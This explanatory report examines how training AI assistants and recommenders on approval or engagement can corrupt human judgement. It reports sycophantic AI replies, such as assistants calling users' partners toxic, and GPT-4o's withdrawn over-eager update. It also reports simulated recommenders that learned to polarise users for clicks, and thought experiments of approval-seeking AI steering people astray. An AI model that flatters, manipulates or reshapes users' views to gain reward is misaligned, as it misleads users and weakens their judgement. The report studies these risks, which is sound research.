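# How systems optimised for approval or engagement can corrupt human judgement without intent

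## What the arguments claim and the terms they use

Many systems choose what to show people based on how people responded before. Developers train chat assistants partly on users' ratings, video sites rank clips by how long people watch, and news sites test two headlines and keep the one that draws more clicks. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that this kind of selection can corrupt human judgement. They say people come to believe claims that were presented persuasively, whether or not there was good reason to believe them, and may in time get worse at telling a good answer from a pleasing one. This can happen even if nobody deceives them and they get exactly what they chose.

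### An example

Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant whether her partner's two days of silence amount to manipulation. She describes the quarrel from her own side. The assistant could reply that silence after a quarrel has many causes and ask what she considers fair treatment, or it could affirm her feelings and call the silence manipulative. Like many users before her, she presses the thumbs-up button more often after affirming replies. The developers use these ratings in training, so the next version of the assistant gives affirming replies more often. She returns the next evening with another incident, and a week later she asks whether she should leave him.

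The woman is invented, but her conversations resemble real ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to grade 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. (Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.) In one group of conversations about romantic troubles, the assistant labelled partners toxic or narcissistic and told users to leave. The users kept asking whether they were in the wrong and accepted the assistant's verdicts. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Across all conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential for each kind of distortion. These figures describe potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a person went on to believe or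 do.

The assistant in the woman's story need not have lied. Given only her account, "manipulative" may even be a fair reading of it. Sharma and colleagues found that outright fabrication was uncommon among conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality. Far more often, the assistant endorsed something the user already believed or gave a precise answer to a question that nobody could answer precisely.

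The story doesn't require anyone to have planned the outcome either. The developers wanted replies that people would find helpful. The training procedure made highly rated replies more likely, and it would have done the same for cautious replies if users had preferred them.

### The argument in five premises

The arguments in this field differ in their details, but they share a common core:

1. A process selects a system's outputs by a measure of human response.
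2. That response depends on a judgement that can go wrong.
3. Some outputs raise the measure by acting on the judgement, and not by being better.
4. Enough selection finds those outputs.
5. Repeated exposure to them changes the judgement itself.

If all five hold, the system comes to give people what sways them instead of what deserves their agreement, and the people whose responses steer the selection become less able to notice. This report uses "judge" to mean the person whose response decides which outputs the process keeps or rewards, or a computer model that stands in for that person.

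Premise 1 usually needs qualification, because systems are rarely optimised for human response alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several questions behind the company's training signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Users' reactions count again before launch, when the company gives a new model to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage patterns. How much the argument applies to a given product therefore depends on how heavily human response is weighted relative to everything else.

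The second premise is more plausible in some domains than in others. A programmer who asks for code can run it, and if it fails, a pleasant tone will not earn it a good rating, but someone who asks what her partner was thinking has no such test. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues found potential distortion in fewer than 1% of conversations about software development, though such conversations also touch on fewer personal values.

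Premise 3 claims only that certain outputs exist. Two replies may contain the same information, but one opens by praising the question. A reply may also add false precision. In some of the Claude conversations, the assistant wrote romantic messages for users and gave probabilities of success and exact times to send them. Such numbers can earn approval because they look like knowledge.

Whether selection finds such outputs depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the process searches for outputs that score well. Picking the better of two drafts applies very little pressure, while a training run that compares huge numbers of replies applies a lot. If even a small share of the possible replies score well by flattering the judge, a search that large will probably find some.

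Without premise 5, the argument would describe a product that misleads people without making them worse at judging, so they could still catch the fault later. Premise 5 turns the process into a loop, because people rate next month's replies after spending a month reading this month's.

None of the premises mentions intent. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI systems, also leaves it out. The paper defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and does not assume that anyone wanted the change. Its clearest example is from 2022, when Google asked its engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether LaMDA, a language model for conversation, used discriminatory language. While talking to the model, Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient. Google had no wish to persuade him of this, and his supervisor dismissed the idea. Somebody always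 chooses the measure a system is optimised for, and may choose it carelessly, and some companies may set out to hook their users, but the argument does not depend on either.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. An exam mark is a proxy for learning, and a thumbs-up is a proxy for how much a reply helped someone. Proxies are useful because they usually rise and fall with what they represent. Goodhart's law is the observation that this connection tends to weaken once people use the proxy as a target.

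The law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalled that around 1970 he estimated an equation that predicted how much money the British public would hold, given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending, since interest rates alone could keep the money supply in check if the equation held. The controls ended in 1971. Within about two years, the broad measure of money that the Bank watched most closely had grown far faster than the equation predicted.

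Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of the problem to how the banks responded to the new rules. Once free to compete, they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans, which inflated the statistic. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank watched less closely, remained predictable. Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. In what he called a "jocular footnote", he wrote, roughly, that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government relies on it for control. The footnote appeared in a paper for a 1975 conference in Australia, which he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

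The banks in this story were competing for customers. They had no designs on the statistic, and they spoiled it anyway.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997, online 2009), a paper on the spread of audits in British universities. Drawing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is broader than Goodhart's and less careful, since many targets remain tolerable measures. Later writers have distinguished several variants of the law, in which measures fail for different reasons.

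### How ratings and rankings select outputs

Preference-based training adjusts a model towards outputs that people prefer. As OpenAI describes its procedure, developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The model produces responses to a prompt, reward signals determine each response's rating, and developers update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. They repeat this cycle many times.

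People cannot rate every response in such a run, so developers often train a second model to predict their choices. This is a preference model. It learns from pairs of outputs for which someone has recorded which one they liked better. In its usual form the preference model gives each output a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

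The formula predicts that people choose A over B about 73% of the time when A scores one point higher, and about 88% of the time when it scores two points higher. The scores then serve as the reward in training. The formula has no term for why people chose a response, so A's score rises as much when they chose it because it was flattering as when they chose it because it was accurate. Developers have since added other sources of training data, such as synthetic examples based on written principles, but Sharma and colleagues describe human feedback as still central. They also note that most preference data record what people like in the short term.

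Engagement ranking applies a similar idea to items that already exist. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time or return visits. For each video or post, the software estimates how likely a particular person is to click or how long they will watch, and it puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. It then records what the person does and uses that to correct its estimates. Chatbots can also be optimised for engagement. According to *Artificial Influence*, the designers of the companion chatbot Xiaoice optimised it for the number of conversational turns in a session. In their in-house study, sessions averaged 23 turns, compared with nine for text-message conversations between people.

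Approval is a favourable response to an output at the time of seeing it. People can engage with something without approving of it, for example by watching an infuriating video to the end. One worry about engagement ranking, which bears directly on premise 5, is that a system scored on predicting clicks might score better if its users became more predictable, for instance by becoming more extreme. *Artificial Influence* cites a simulation by a Berkeley group in which a recommender changed the preferences of simulated users, but in 2023 its authors thought it unclear whether this was happening to real users.

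### Sycophancy, autonomy and dependence

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so agreeing with a user who is right does not count. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, even when the user's message mentioned deception or manipulation. The figure does not measure how many of those affirmations were mistaken. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too eager to please. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

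Epistemic autonomy is the ability to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for oneself, including reasons for trusting others. A patient who chooses a surgeon by her record, and would go elsewhere if it worsened, exercises this autonomy even though he knows nothing about surgery. Epistemic dependence means holding a belief because one trusts another's judgement, when one lacks the evidence or does not use it. The same patient depends on the surgeon for his belief that he needs the operation. Autonomy and dependence can therefore coexist, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued that depending on experts is often rational.

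Sharma and colleagues also consider it normal and appropriate to defer to doctors, but they were troubled by cases in which users consulted the assistant before doing almost anything, even on whether to shower or eat first, and became distressed at the thought of losing access to it.

### Influence, accuracy and the ability to judge

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a system influences people, the second is that it makes their beliefs less accurate, and the third is that it weakens their ability to judge.

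Influence is not harmful in itself. A good weather forecast changes what people believe and leaves them better off. A researcher can show influence by comparing people's beliefs before and after they use a system, or by comparing the beliefs of people who used it with those of people who did not.

Identifying a loss of accuracy requires an independent way of knowing the truth. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If an assistant leads him to think the land is degraded scrub, he holds a false belief and may act on it. He can still assess evidence, and visiting the site could correct his belief.

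A person's abilities can decline while all their beliefs stay true. Someone who always asks a reliable assistant may hold only correct opinions and still lose the ability to spot a wrong one, which will matter when the assistant fails. To detect this, a researcher has to test the person without the system. A lost skill does not always matter, however. Few people can still navigate by the stars, and *Who's in Charge?* does not count that as a loss of empowerment for people who have satellite navigation. It would count the loss of a skill that people need for seeing the world accurately or for acting on their own values.

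Premises 1 to 4 support, at most, the claim about accuracy. Only premise 5 supports the claim about ability, and evidence that a chatbot changed someone's mind once does not establish that claim.

### The supporting arguments and the objections

Four arguments fill in particular premises, and two lines of criticism bear on the whole:

- The argument from optimisation holds that a hard enough search for high scores will turn up outputs that score well by working on the judge, which concerns premises 3 and 4.
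- The argument from the feeling of clarity holds that people tend to stop inquiring once they feel they have understood, so that an output can win approval by producing the feeling without the understanding, which concerns premise 3.
- The argument from constant agreement holds that even someone who reasons well can grow confident in a false belief when every reply supports it, which concerns premise 5 and also suggests that the fallible judgement in premise 2 need not be a foolish one.
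- The argument from dependence holds that people who hand over their judging lose the practice, or the independent evidence, that they would need to check the answers, which concerns premise 5.
- The dispute over intent takes the process as described and asks whether acting on someone's judgement, in the sense of premise 3, is manipulation when nobody meant to do it.
- The sceptical view holds that people are harder to sway than premises 3 and 5 suppose, and that they often come away from these systems better informed than before.

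## Why selecting for approval selects for what sways the judge

According to the argument from optimisation, the harder a process selects for approval, the more of the winner's score may come from its ability to win people over, regardless of its quality. Whether this happens depends on how approval fails as a measure of quality, and Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

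*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) separates four variants of the law and covers measures of every kind. The examples here are invented, and in each the measure is a person's judgement.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a score reflects things other than quality, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors in the measure. For example, a teacher reads thirty essays and picks the best. She read some when she was rested and others late at night, and one discusses her favourite novel. The top essay probably owes part of its place to this kind of luck, and a colleague who marked the pile again would probably rank it a little lower.

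Extremal Goodhart arises when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. People tend to trust specific answers, which makes sense in everyday conversation because someone who can name a place's street and opening hours has usually been there. A process that searches for the most trusted answer can go far beyond the cases where people learned this rule. It may arrive at answers like the ones Sharma and colleagues found, with percentages and exact times for romantic messages. In answers like these, extra detail is a sign that the speaker is making things up.

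In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Suppose patients notice that doctors who explain things patiently also tend to diagnose well, because both require enough time with each person. If a clinic then teaches its rushed doctors a patient manner, its patients will be more satisfied, but the diagnoses will be just as hurried.

In adversarial Goodhart, other agents learn what the measure rewards and use it for their own purposes. For example, shoppers trust a product review more if it admits a small fault. Once sellers discover this, they write fake reviews that praise the product but complain about its packaging.

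Only the adversarial variant needs a second party. That party must have different goals and respond to the measure, as the banks did in Goodhart's case, but need not be hostile. The other three variants can occur when one person chooses among things that have no goals, such as melons at a market stall. The argument from optimisation therefore doesn't require a deceiver. A training procedure has no interests, but it still selects for errors in people's ratings, pushes outputs beyond familiar cases and changes the signs of quality without changing the quality.

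### Merit and appeal

A small calculation shows how much the errors can matter. Suppose every reply has some merit, which is what the judge is trying to detect, and some appeal, which raises her opinion of the reply without making it better. Her score is the sum of the two:

score = merit + appeal.

Suppose also that merit and appeal are independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve), each with an average of zero. Merit has a standard deviation of 1, so all figures below are in standard deviations of merit. A system generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

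The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If replies had no appeal at all, the winner's merit would therefore be about 2.51. With appeal in the mixture, the judge has to share the credit for a high score between the two components, and under these assumptions each gets credit in proportion to its variance:

expected merit = score × (variance of merit) / (variance of merit + variance of appeal).

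When appeal varies as much as merit, each accounts for half of the winner's expected score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's expected score is about 3.55 and its expected merit is about 1.77. When appeal has three times the spread of merit, its variance is nine times as large, and merit accounts for a tenth of the winner's expected score. That score is then about 7.9, with 7.1 from appeal and 0.79 from merit.

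| Appeal | Winner's score | Merit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| Same spread as merit | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Three times the spread | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| Three times the spread, partly at the cost of merit (correlation −0.5) | 6.63 | −0.47 | 7.11 |

In the third row, the winner is still better than an average reply, and generating more replies improves it further. With 10,000 replies instead of 100, the winner's expected merit rises from 0.79 to about 1.22, while its appeal rises from 7.1 to about 11. As long as merit and appeal are independent and normally distributed, selecting for approval still finds good replies, though inefficiently.

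The judge will still overrate nearly every winner in the same way. A reply that seems to her to be worth 7.9 is worth 0.79. Someone who knew both spreads could correct for this by dividing every score by ten, but few people know how strongly presentation sways them, and she cannot learn this from the winners.

### Heavy tails and trade-offs

The reassuring part of this result depends on appeal following a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Appeal may not follow one, because most compliments do little for most people, but now and then a reply may say exactly what someone longs to hear.

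Suppose again that merit and ordinary appeal have equal spreads, but that one reply in a thousand also happens to hit such a spot, which adds 20 points to its score. Any reply that does so will beat all those that don't. A batch of 100 replies usually contains none, and the winner's expected merit is about 1.6, slightly below the earlier 1.77. A batch of 1,000 contains at least one about 63% of the time, and the winner's merit is then likely to be mediocre. Searching ten times as many replies therefore lowers the winner's expected merit to about 0.97.

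In this example the jackpots are all the same size, so a much longer search would eventually start choosing among them on merit. If appeal instead has a heavy-tailed distribution, its extreme values thin out so slowly that a longer search keeps finding bigger jackpots. A reply could reach a score of 50 through enormous merit, through moderately high merit and appeal, or through ordinary merit and enormous appeal. If merit does not also have a heavy tail, the last explanation becomes overwhelmingly likely as scores rise. The winner's expected merit then falls back towards the average, so selection does almost nothing to improve merit.

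Merit also has a heavy tail if a few replies are enormously valuable, as a correct diagnosis of a rare disease would be. A hard search may then find those replies instead. The outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and the mathematics cannot determine that for human judges.

The result is worse if more appealing replies tend to have less merit. For example, it is difficult to be honest about a poor business plan and also please its author. Praise also takes up room that a warning could have used. The last row of the table assumes a correlation of −0.5 between merit and appeal, with appeal again spread three times as widely as merit. The winner's expected merit is then −0.47, lower than that of a reply picked at random. Searching more replies lowers it further, to about −0.73 for the winner among 10,000.

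This reversal, where the winner is worse than average, happens only when the strength of the negative correlation between merit and appeal, multiplied by the spread of appeal, exceeds the spread of merit. If the spread of appeal is three times that of merit, any correlation below about −0.33 is enough. If the spreads are equal, any trade-off short of a perfect one reduces the benefit of selection but doesn't make the winner worse than average. Selecting for approval can therefore improve quality only a little, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Experiments that train language models on ratings are one way to find out which happens in practice.

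### Wei Dai's argument

All these calculations assume that some outputs have great appeal. In 2018 the computer scientist Wei Dai gave a reason to expect this, starting from two familiar weaknesses of machine-learning systems. One is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a system misclassifies it. The other is distributional shift, in which a system becomes unreliable on inputs unlike those it learned from.

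Dai saw no reason to think human values were free of such weaknesses. People's sense of what is good came from evolution and upbringing in a limited range of circumstances. Outside that range, they may approve of things because of features that no longer have much to do with anything they care about.

Dai thought that even "aligned" AI systems, meaning those that sincerely serve what their users want, could unintentionally corrupt human values. They might give people so much power, or put them in such strange new circumstances, that moral development could not keep up. They might also offer pleasures that part of a person's motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do to some extent. And a system that tries to work out what people like most would, in effect, be searching for adversarial examples on their values.

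This last step works the same way as the calculation about merit and appeal. If everything a person might be shown were ranked by how much she would approve of it, the things near the top would include both those that are best for her and those her judgement overrates most. A system searching only for what she likes will choose from the top of that ranking. If she asks for the most convincing argument on a moral question, it may return a sound argument or one that is wrong in a way she is badly placed to notice. This can happen even if the system has no preference for wrong arguments, as long as it counts convincing her as success.

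How worrying this is depends on how often human judgement fails. Dai said that the comparison with machine learning had changed his view on this. He had thought of human errors as like software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but came to think it likely that people judge sensibly only within a small region of possible situations and badly outside it. The comparison makes this conceivable, but it does not establish how large the region is. Someone who thinks people judge well in most situations can accept every other step of the argument and still expect far less harm.

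An early commenter asked what it could mean for a person's values to be wrong. When an image classifier calls a panda a gibbon, we can check the label against the animal. If someone comes to value a life of endless games, there seems to be no comparable fact to check her values against, because they are themselves the standard. Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but suggested that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone can support after long reflection seems to have a better claim on her than one that a stray cosmic ray put into her brain, and a value that comes from applying her judgement to a situation it was never fitted to resembles the cosmic-ray case. He added that people evaluate the world through mental models, which can certainly be wrong. For example, a charity that achieves little may raise a lot of money because its appeals trigger the part of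 the mind that estimates how much good a gift will do.

His stronger answer is the point about mental models, which covers much of what approval-based systems do. When an assistant persuades a woman that her partner is manipulating her, she acquires a belief about another person that can be false whatever her values are. The puzzle about mistaken values remains when a system changes what someone cares about but not her factual beliefs.

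People may recognise that their values misfired only when it is too late. A gambler may see his mistake clearly the next morning, after the casino has made its money. This delay is missing from the dilemma presented in another reply, that nobody can solve the problem if people can never recognise the situations in which their values misfire, and that there is no problem to solve if they can.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

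The philosopher and mathematician Stuart Armstrong had reached a similar conclusion in 2014 through an extreme thought experiment. He imagined a superintelligent AI with evil aims that can only design possible futures and show them to people. If the people approve of a future, it comes about. The AI must describe each future honestly, so it can choose only which ones to show.

Armstrong argued that an AI could do great harm by designing a "siren world", a future that seems irresistible to the person inspecting it but hides terrible features. Such a world might look strange at first, with a hint of something deeper. The more the inspector explores it, the better she seems to understand her own values, and whenever she has a doubt, further study resolves it. The suffering is in places she never inspects.

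He argued that inspection would fail because people judge a world by a limited set of criteria, including their values, their measures and any clever tests they devise to find out what is really going on. A whole future is vastly more complicated than any such set, so many worlds could pass every test and still be dreadful in every respect the tests don't cover.

Armstrong then removed the evil AI from the scenario. If siren worlds are possible, an exhaustive search for the future that people would rate highest could find one that nobody had built. He worried more about "marketing worlds", which hide no deliberate evil. A marketing world is better than any other at seeming good, but nothing ensures that it is good.

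Armstrong argued that being good may not be the easiest way to look good. He imagined two superintelligences trying to impress the same inspector. One looks after happy people and leaves them free, while the other controls puppets that can display any feeling on demand. The second can make its puppets show exactly what the inspector's scale rewards, whereas free and happy people spend much of their time on things the scale doesn't measure.

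Extra checks don't solve the problem if the search takes them into account. Suppose the inspectors read a summary of each world, run automatic tests on those that look best, and then examine in person the ones that pass. The search will then favour worlds that have a good summary, pass the tests and impress the inspectors in person. The checks make such worlds rarer, but the search still selects for them.

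The thought experiment has a hidden premise, noted in a later comment. Marketing worlds are bad only if improving what the inspectors measure worsens what they care about but don't measure. If the two improved together, the highest-rated world would be excellent. The same condition separates the third row of the table from the fourth, and the contest between the superintelligences makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. The evil AI is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart, while the search without a builder involves only the regressional and extremal variants.

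### The superintelligent messiah

The inspectors in Armstrong's story approve or reject a whole future at once, but in a 2018 thought experiment about a "superintelligent messiah", people reach a bad future through many small approvals. The thought experiment concerns corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI system accepts correction and helps people stay in control of it. A wise and charismatic leader can seem corrigible because he listens to criticism, explains his plans and sincerely tries to help. His followers are free to refuse him but never want to, and they may follow him into disaster.

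In the story, a team builds an AI that does only what its operators would approve of. It calms a world on the edge of war, cures diseases and ends hunger. It then lets people move into a virtual world, and nearly everyone goes, because those who have moved are plainly flourishing. There they ask for greater intelligence and deeper states of mind, and eventually choose to spend eternity in perfect tranquillity. One philosopher who stayed behind asks the AI to help suffering wild animals. The AI could ask the others to give up some of their computing power for this, and it agrees that they would have cared about the animals if they had thought about it first. But they would disapprove of being disturbed now, and the AI was built to win their approval.

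Nobody in the story lies, and at every step the people would say they were glad of the last one. The mistake is to assume that a series of steps leads somewhere good if people endorse each step as they take it. A milder case is staying up until four in the morning because one more episode seemed like a good idea each time. The story shows that approval at each step would not rule out such a path, though it does not show that an approval-seeking system would actually follow one.

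### Could explicit reasoning protect people?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, thought Dai's comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed. He agreed that people's quick intuitions could be badly wrong outside the environments they are used to. But he thought people can also reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond their understanding, which should help them detect an adversarial example. He pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in circumstances very different from those in which humans evolved. Image classifiers, by contrast, fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly.

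Dai accepted that reasoning might lead people to correct judgements if they had enough time and could talk things over with friendly people. He expected it to go wrong often in the short and medium term, and thought perhaps only a few people reason well enough to ever reach correct judgements this way. Explicit reasoning might also have its own adversarial examples, such as arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

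Dai did see some protection in having two ways of judging. When an argument leads to a conclusion that feels monstrous, or an attractive offer looks bad on paper, the conflict makes people hesitate. But both can fail in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion and finds reasons for it, or one can produce a judgement so confident that it overrides the other. Dai thought this protection works fairly well against other humans' attempts to sway people, though he counted Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as failures, and he doubted it would hold against much stronger optimisation. Shah agreed on balance but still thought that reasoning's success in new environments made the case less clear.

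Another participant reversed Shah's point, arguing that reflection is the danger. A grand theory can convince people that they must kill a whole class to bring about a golden age, and their gut feeling that this is wrong saves them. Dai replied that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined someone who discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious, and who must decide whether to shut it down. Few people would have a gut feeling worth trusting in that case. Dai came to think that intuition and reasoning should each check the other.

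If reasoning takes time and discussion to work, people are easiest to sway when they rate an output alone and within seconds, which is how they rate most chatbot replies. They are harder to sway when they can return to a question later or ask someone who has not seen the same output. Shah hoped that the people who supervise AI systems could be protected by training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out that this would help only the people whose judgements shape the AI system. The system then serves ordinary users, who cannot be replaced with trained supervisors.

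### Is it a problem about AI?

Christiano mainly objected that the messiah story had little to do with AI. One could tell the same story about a civilisation that slowly acquired more powerful technology without ever building an AI. He allowed that AI might speed up other kinds of progress more than it speeds up careful deliberation, but he regarded that as a separate problem from alignment that would need different solutions. He still agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating values.

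Dai had already conceded that new addictions and other risky technologies would appear without AI, though he expected AI to make the problem much worse. He answered Christiano that the two problems might not be separable, because the way developers align an AI system affects which kinds of work it does well, and so which kinds of progress it speeds up most. In a toy case from the discussion, someone in a world without nuclear weapons builds an aligned AI that is brilliant at weapons design and only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would rather that nobody had the weapons, but once several countries have access to the AI, each has reason to use it, and the AI does what each one wants.

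This dispute matters less than it might seem for whether approval can corrupt judgement, because it is partly about which problems should count as "alignment". If Christiano is right, the mechanism extends beyond the case in Dai's title to headlines, television and electioneering, which people have long selected for approval. Societies have survived those, but that is reassuring only to the extent that new systems search no harder for what wins approval than the old ones did.

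### Would a weaker search be enough?

The calculations above suggest a simple remedy, which is to search less hard. Armstrong proposed picking at random from the futures people find acceptable, or taking the first acceptable one found, instead of choosing the one they rate highest. Siren and marketing worlds score very high but are very rare, so a search that settles for "pretty good" is unlikely to find one.

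Suppose, for illustration, that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random search through 10^110 worlds would find about ten billion acceptable ones and have about one chance in ten billion of finding a bad one. Armstrong also suggested limiting the options to the results of a few important decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices lead to about 33 million futures, too few to be likely to include a marketing world. The limit fails if any of the choices involves switching on another system that optimises for the inspectors' approval, because that system would do the search the limit was meant to prevent.

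Critics pointed out that settling for a lower score does not by itself select for the qualities the inspectors fail to measure, so an acceptable world may lack them too. The remedy avoids the outputs that sway people most without finding the most helpful ones. It also relies on one kind of world being much rarer than the other, and the numbers in the illustration were chosen to make that so.

One commenter in the messiah discussion suggested that developers could limit AI systems in similar ways, by restricting them to a narrow field, holding back their abilities, or having them choose at random among their better options instead of always taking the best. The story's author found this more promising than he had expected, but doubted that a system could be superhuman at engineering or strategy and understand people well enough to accept their corrections without also being superhumanly persuasive.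 A company that limits its search for what users like may also lose them to a competitor that searches harder.

### When changing the user pays

The messiah story originally included a stronger claim, that an approval-seeking AI would have an incentive to turn people into yes-men, since yes-men approve of everything. Christiano objected that the kind of system under discussion selects actions that a person would approve of when shown them, not actions that would make the person more approving afterwards. The story's author withdrew the claim but still expected such a system to change people in some undesirable direction.

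If a system's reward depends only on how a person responds to the present output, changes in that person are a side effect. Many real systems are also rewarded for the person's later responses, so an output can increase the reward by changing the person in ways that affect those responses.

In an invented example, a recommender chooses 100 items for a reader who clicks on calm news 50% of the time and on outraged commentary 30% of the time. After she has seen ten pieces of outraged commentary, she clicks on it 80% of the time. A system that always picks the item most likely to get a click now will show only calm news and collect about 50 clicks. A system that maximises total clicks will start with ten outraged pieces, which bring about three clicks where calm news would have brought five. It will then get about 72 clicks from 90 more outraged pieces, for a total of about 75. Its total overtakes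 the first system's by the seventeenth item. The second system changes the reader's taste even though its objective is only to maximise clicks.

The essay *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* asserts that recommendation algorithms already do this in a primitive form, appearing to follow users' preferences while in practice shaping them. Two simulation studies have examined when that would happen.

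*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, examines systems that seem to have no reason to change anyone. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs, for instance when the articles it shows alter its readers' interests or drive some readers away. Such a shift can occur by accident, and the three researchers asked when an algorithm would come to exploit it.

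The researchers found that a short-sighted objective does not always prevent a system from influencing its own future inputs. They placed an outer loop around the learning algorithm, which compared several learners over a longer period and copied the more successful ones. Each learner was meant to optimise only its immediate results. But a learner that had happened to improve its own future inputs did better by the time of the comparison, so it was more likely to be copied. The researchers tested for this in a simple environment where one action reduces the immediate reward but increases the reward at the next step. A truly short-sighted learner should avoid that action. Some of the learners inside an outer loop chose it, and so at times did Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. In a toy model of content recommendation, strong versions of the outer loop improved the system's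 performance by changing the simulated users.

A company could build an outer loop of this kind without realising it. Suppose it tests ten versions of a recommender, each on its own group of users, and after three months keeps the version with the most clicks. A version that has made its users easier to please has an advantage, even if every version was trained only to predict the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that moving the learners between environments removed this advantage in their simple tests, because a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. Other researchers have proposed penalising a system for the shifts it causes in users' preferences.

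In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh studied systems explicitly designed to maximise long-term engagement. They defined user tampering as a system changing a user's opinions through its recommendations as part of a strategy to increase later engagement. They used causal diagrams to show how this can happen. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. A learning method that maximises total reward can use this route unless the designers block one of its steps.

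They then simulated a recommender of political content trained by Q-learning. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations and then show them content that matched their new views. The program had no political aims, but it learned this strategy because polarised users clicked more predictably, which earned it more reward.

In both studies, the researchers programmed the simulated users so that recommendations could change their interests or opinions, and set by how much. The results show that when people can be changed in profitable ways, some common methods will find those ways without instruction. They don't measure how much recommendations change real readers. A real recommender would also have to discover the strategy from noisy data, in which a shift in someone's politics may take months and have many other causes. If recommendations have little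 effect on real opinions, a recommender has an incentive to change them but little ability to do so.

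## How a feeling of understanding can end inquiry too early

A reply can win more approval than it deserves by flattering the reader or, less obviously, by giving them a sense of having understood something. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argued in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that people use this feeling to decide when to stop thinking. If he is right, an answer that produces the feeling without the understanding can lead people to stop thinking before they find out what is wrong with it.

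### A signal to stop

Nobody has time to investigate everything that matters to them. In his 2022 lecture *Hostile Epistemology*, Nguyen listed some things that mattered to him but that he had failed to check that week, including the reliability of his children's new vitamins, the background of a doctor he saw at a walk-in clinic, and whether his university's updated spreadsheet still calculated grades correctly. People need a quick way to decide that they have thought enough, because a careful inquiry into whether to keep inquiring would use up the time it was meant to save.

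Nguyen proposed that people often use their feelings to decide when to end an inquiry, continuing while they feel confused and moving on once the matter feels clear. He called this a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives up some accuracy for speed. He offered it as a hypothesis that would explain findings from psychology, sociology and history together, and said it needed more empirical work. He did not claim that a feeling of clarity is the only such signal or that relying on it is a fixed part of the mind.

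A feeling of understanding has to be fallible to save people time. If they felt it only when they fully understood something, they would have to finish investigating first. Psychologists have studied one small part of this feeling, the ease of taking something in, which they call fluency. They found that people more readily believe a statement if it is familiar or printed in a more legible font, although neither makes it more likely to be true.

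A system of ideas can imitate understanding much more fully than a clear font can. People who understand a subject see how its facts connect, can explain new cases and can teach others what they understand. They enjoy the moment when they see the connections, and later the ease of explaining things. A system with simple categories and a ready explanation for everything can provide both pleasures. Someone who doesn't care about accuracy can leave out the awkward exceptions that an accurate description has to include. Nguyen took this point from his mother, who told him when he was a child that fast food tasted better than her cooking because the people who made it didn't have to make it nutritious. The imitation also doesn't have to survive close inspection, as long as people feel they have understood before they find the flaws.

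The philosopher J. D. Trout argued that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by how well they predict. Nguyen thought this advice might suit a research community that works on a problem for generations. It is less useful to someone deciding how to vote or where to spend her money, because she must act before anyone has tested the explanations.

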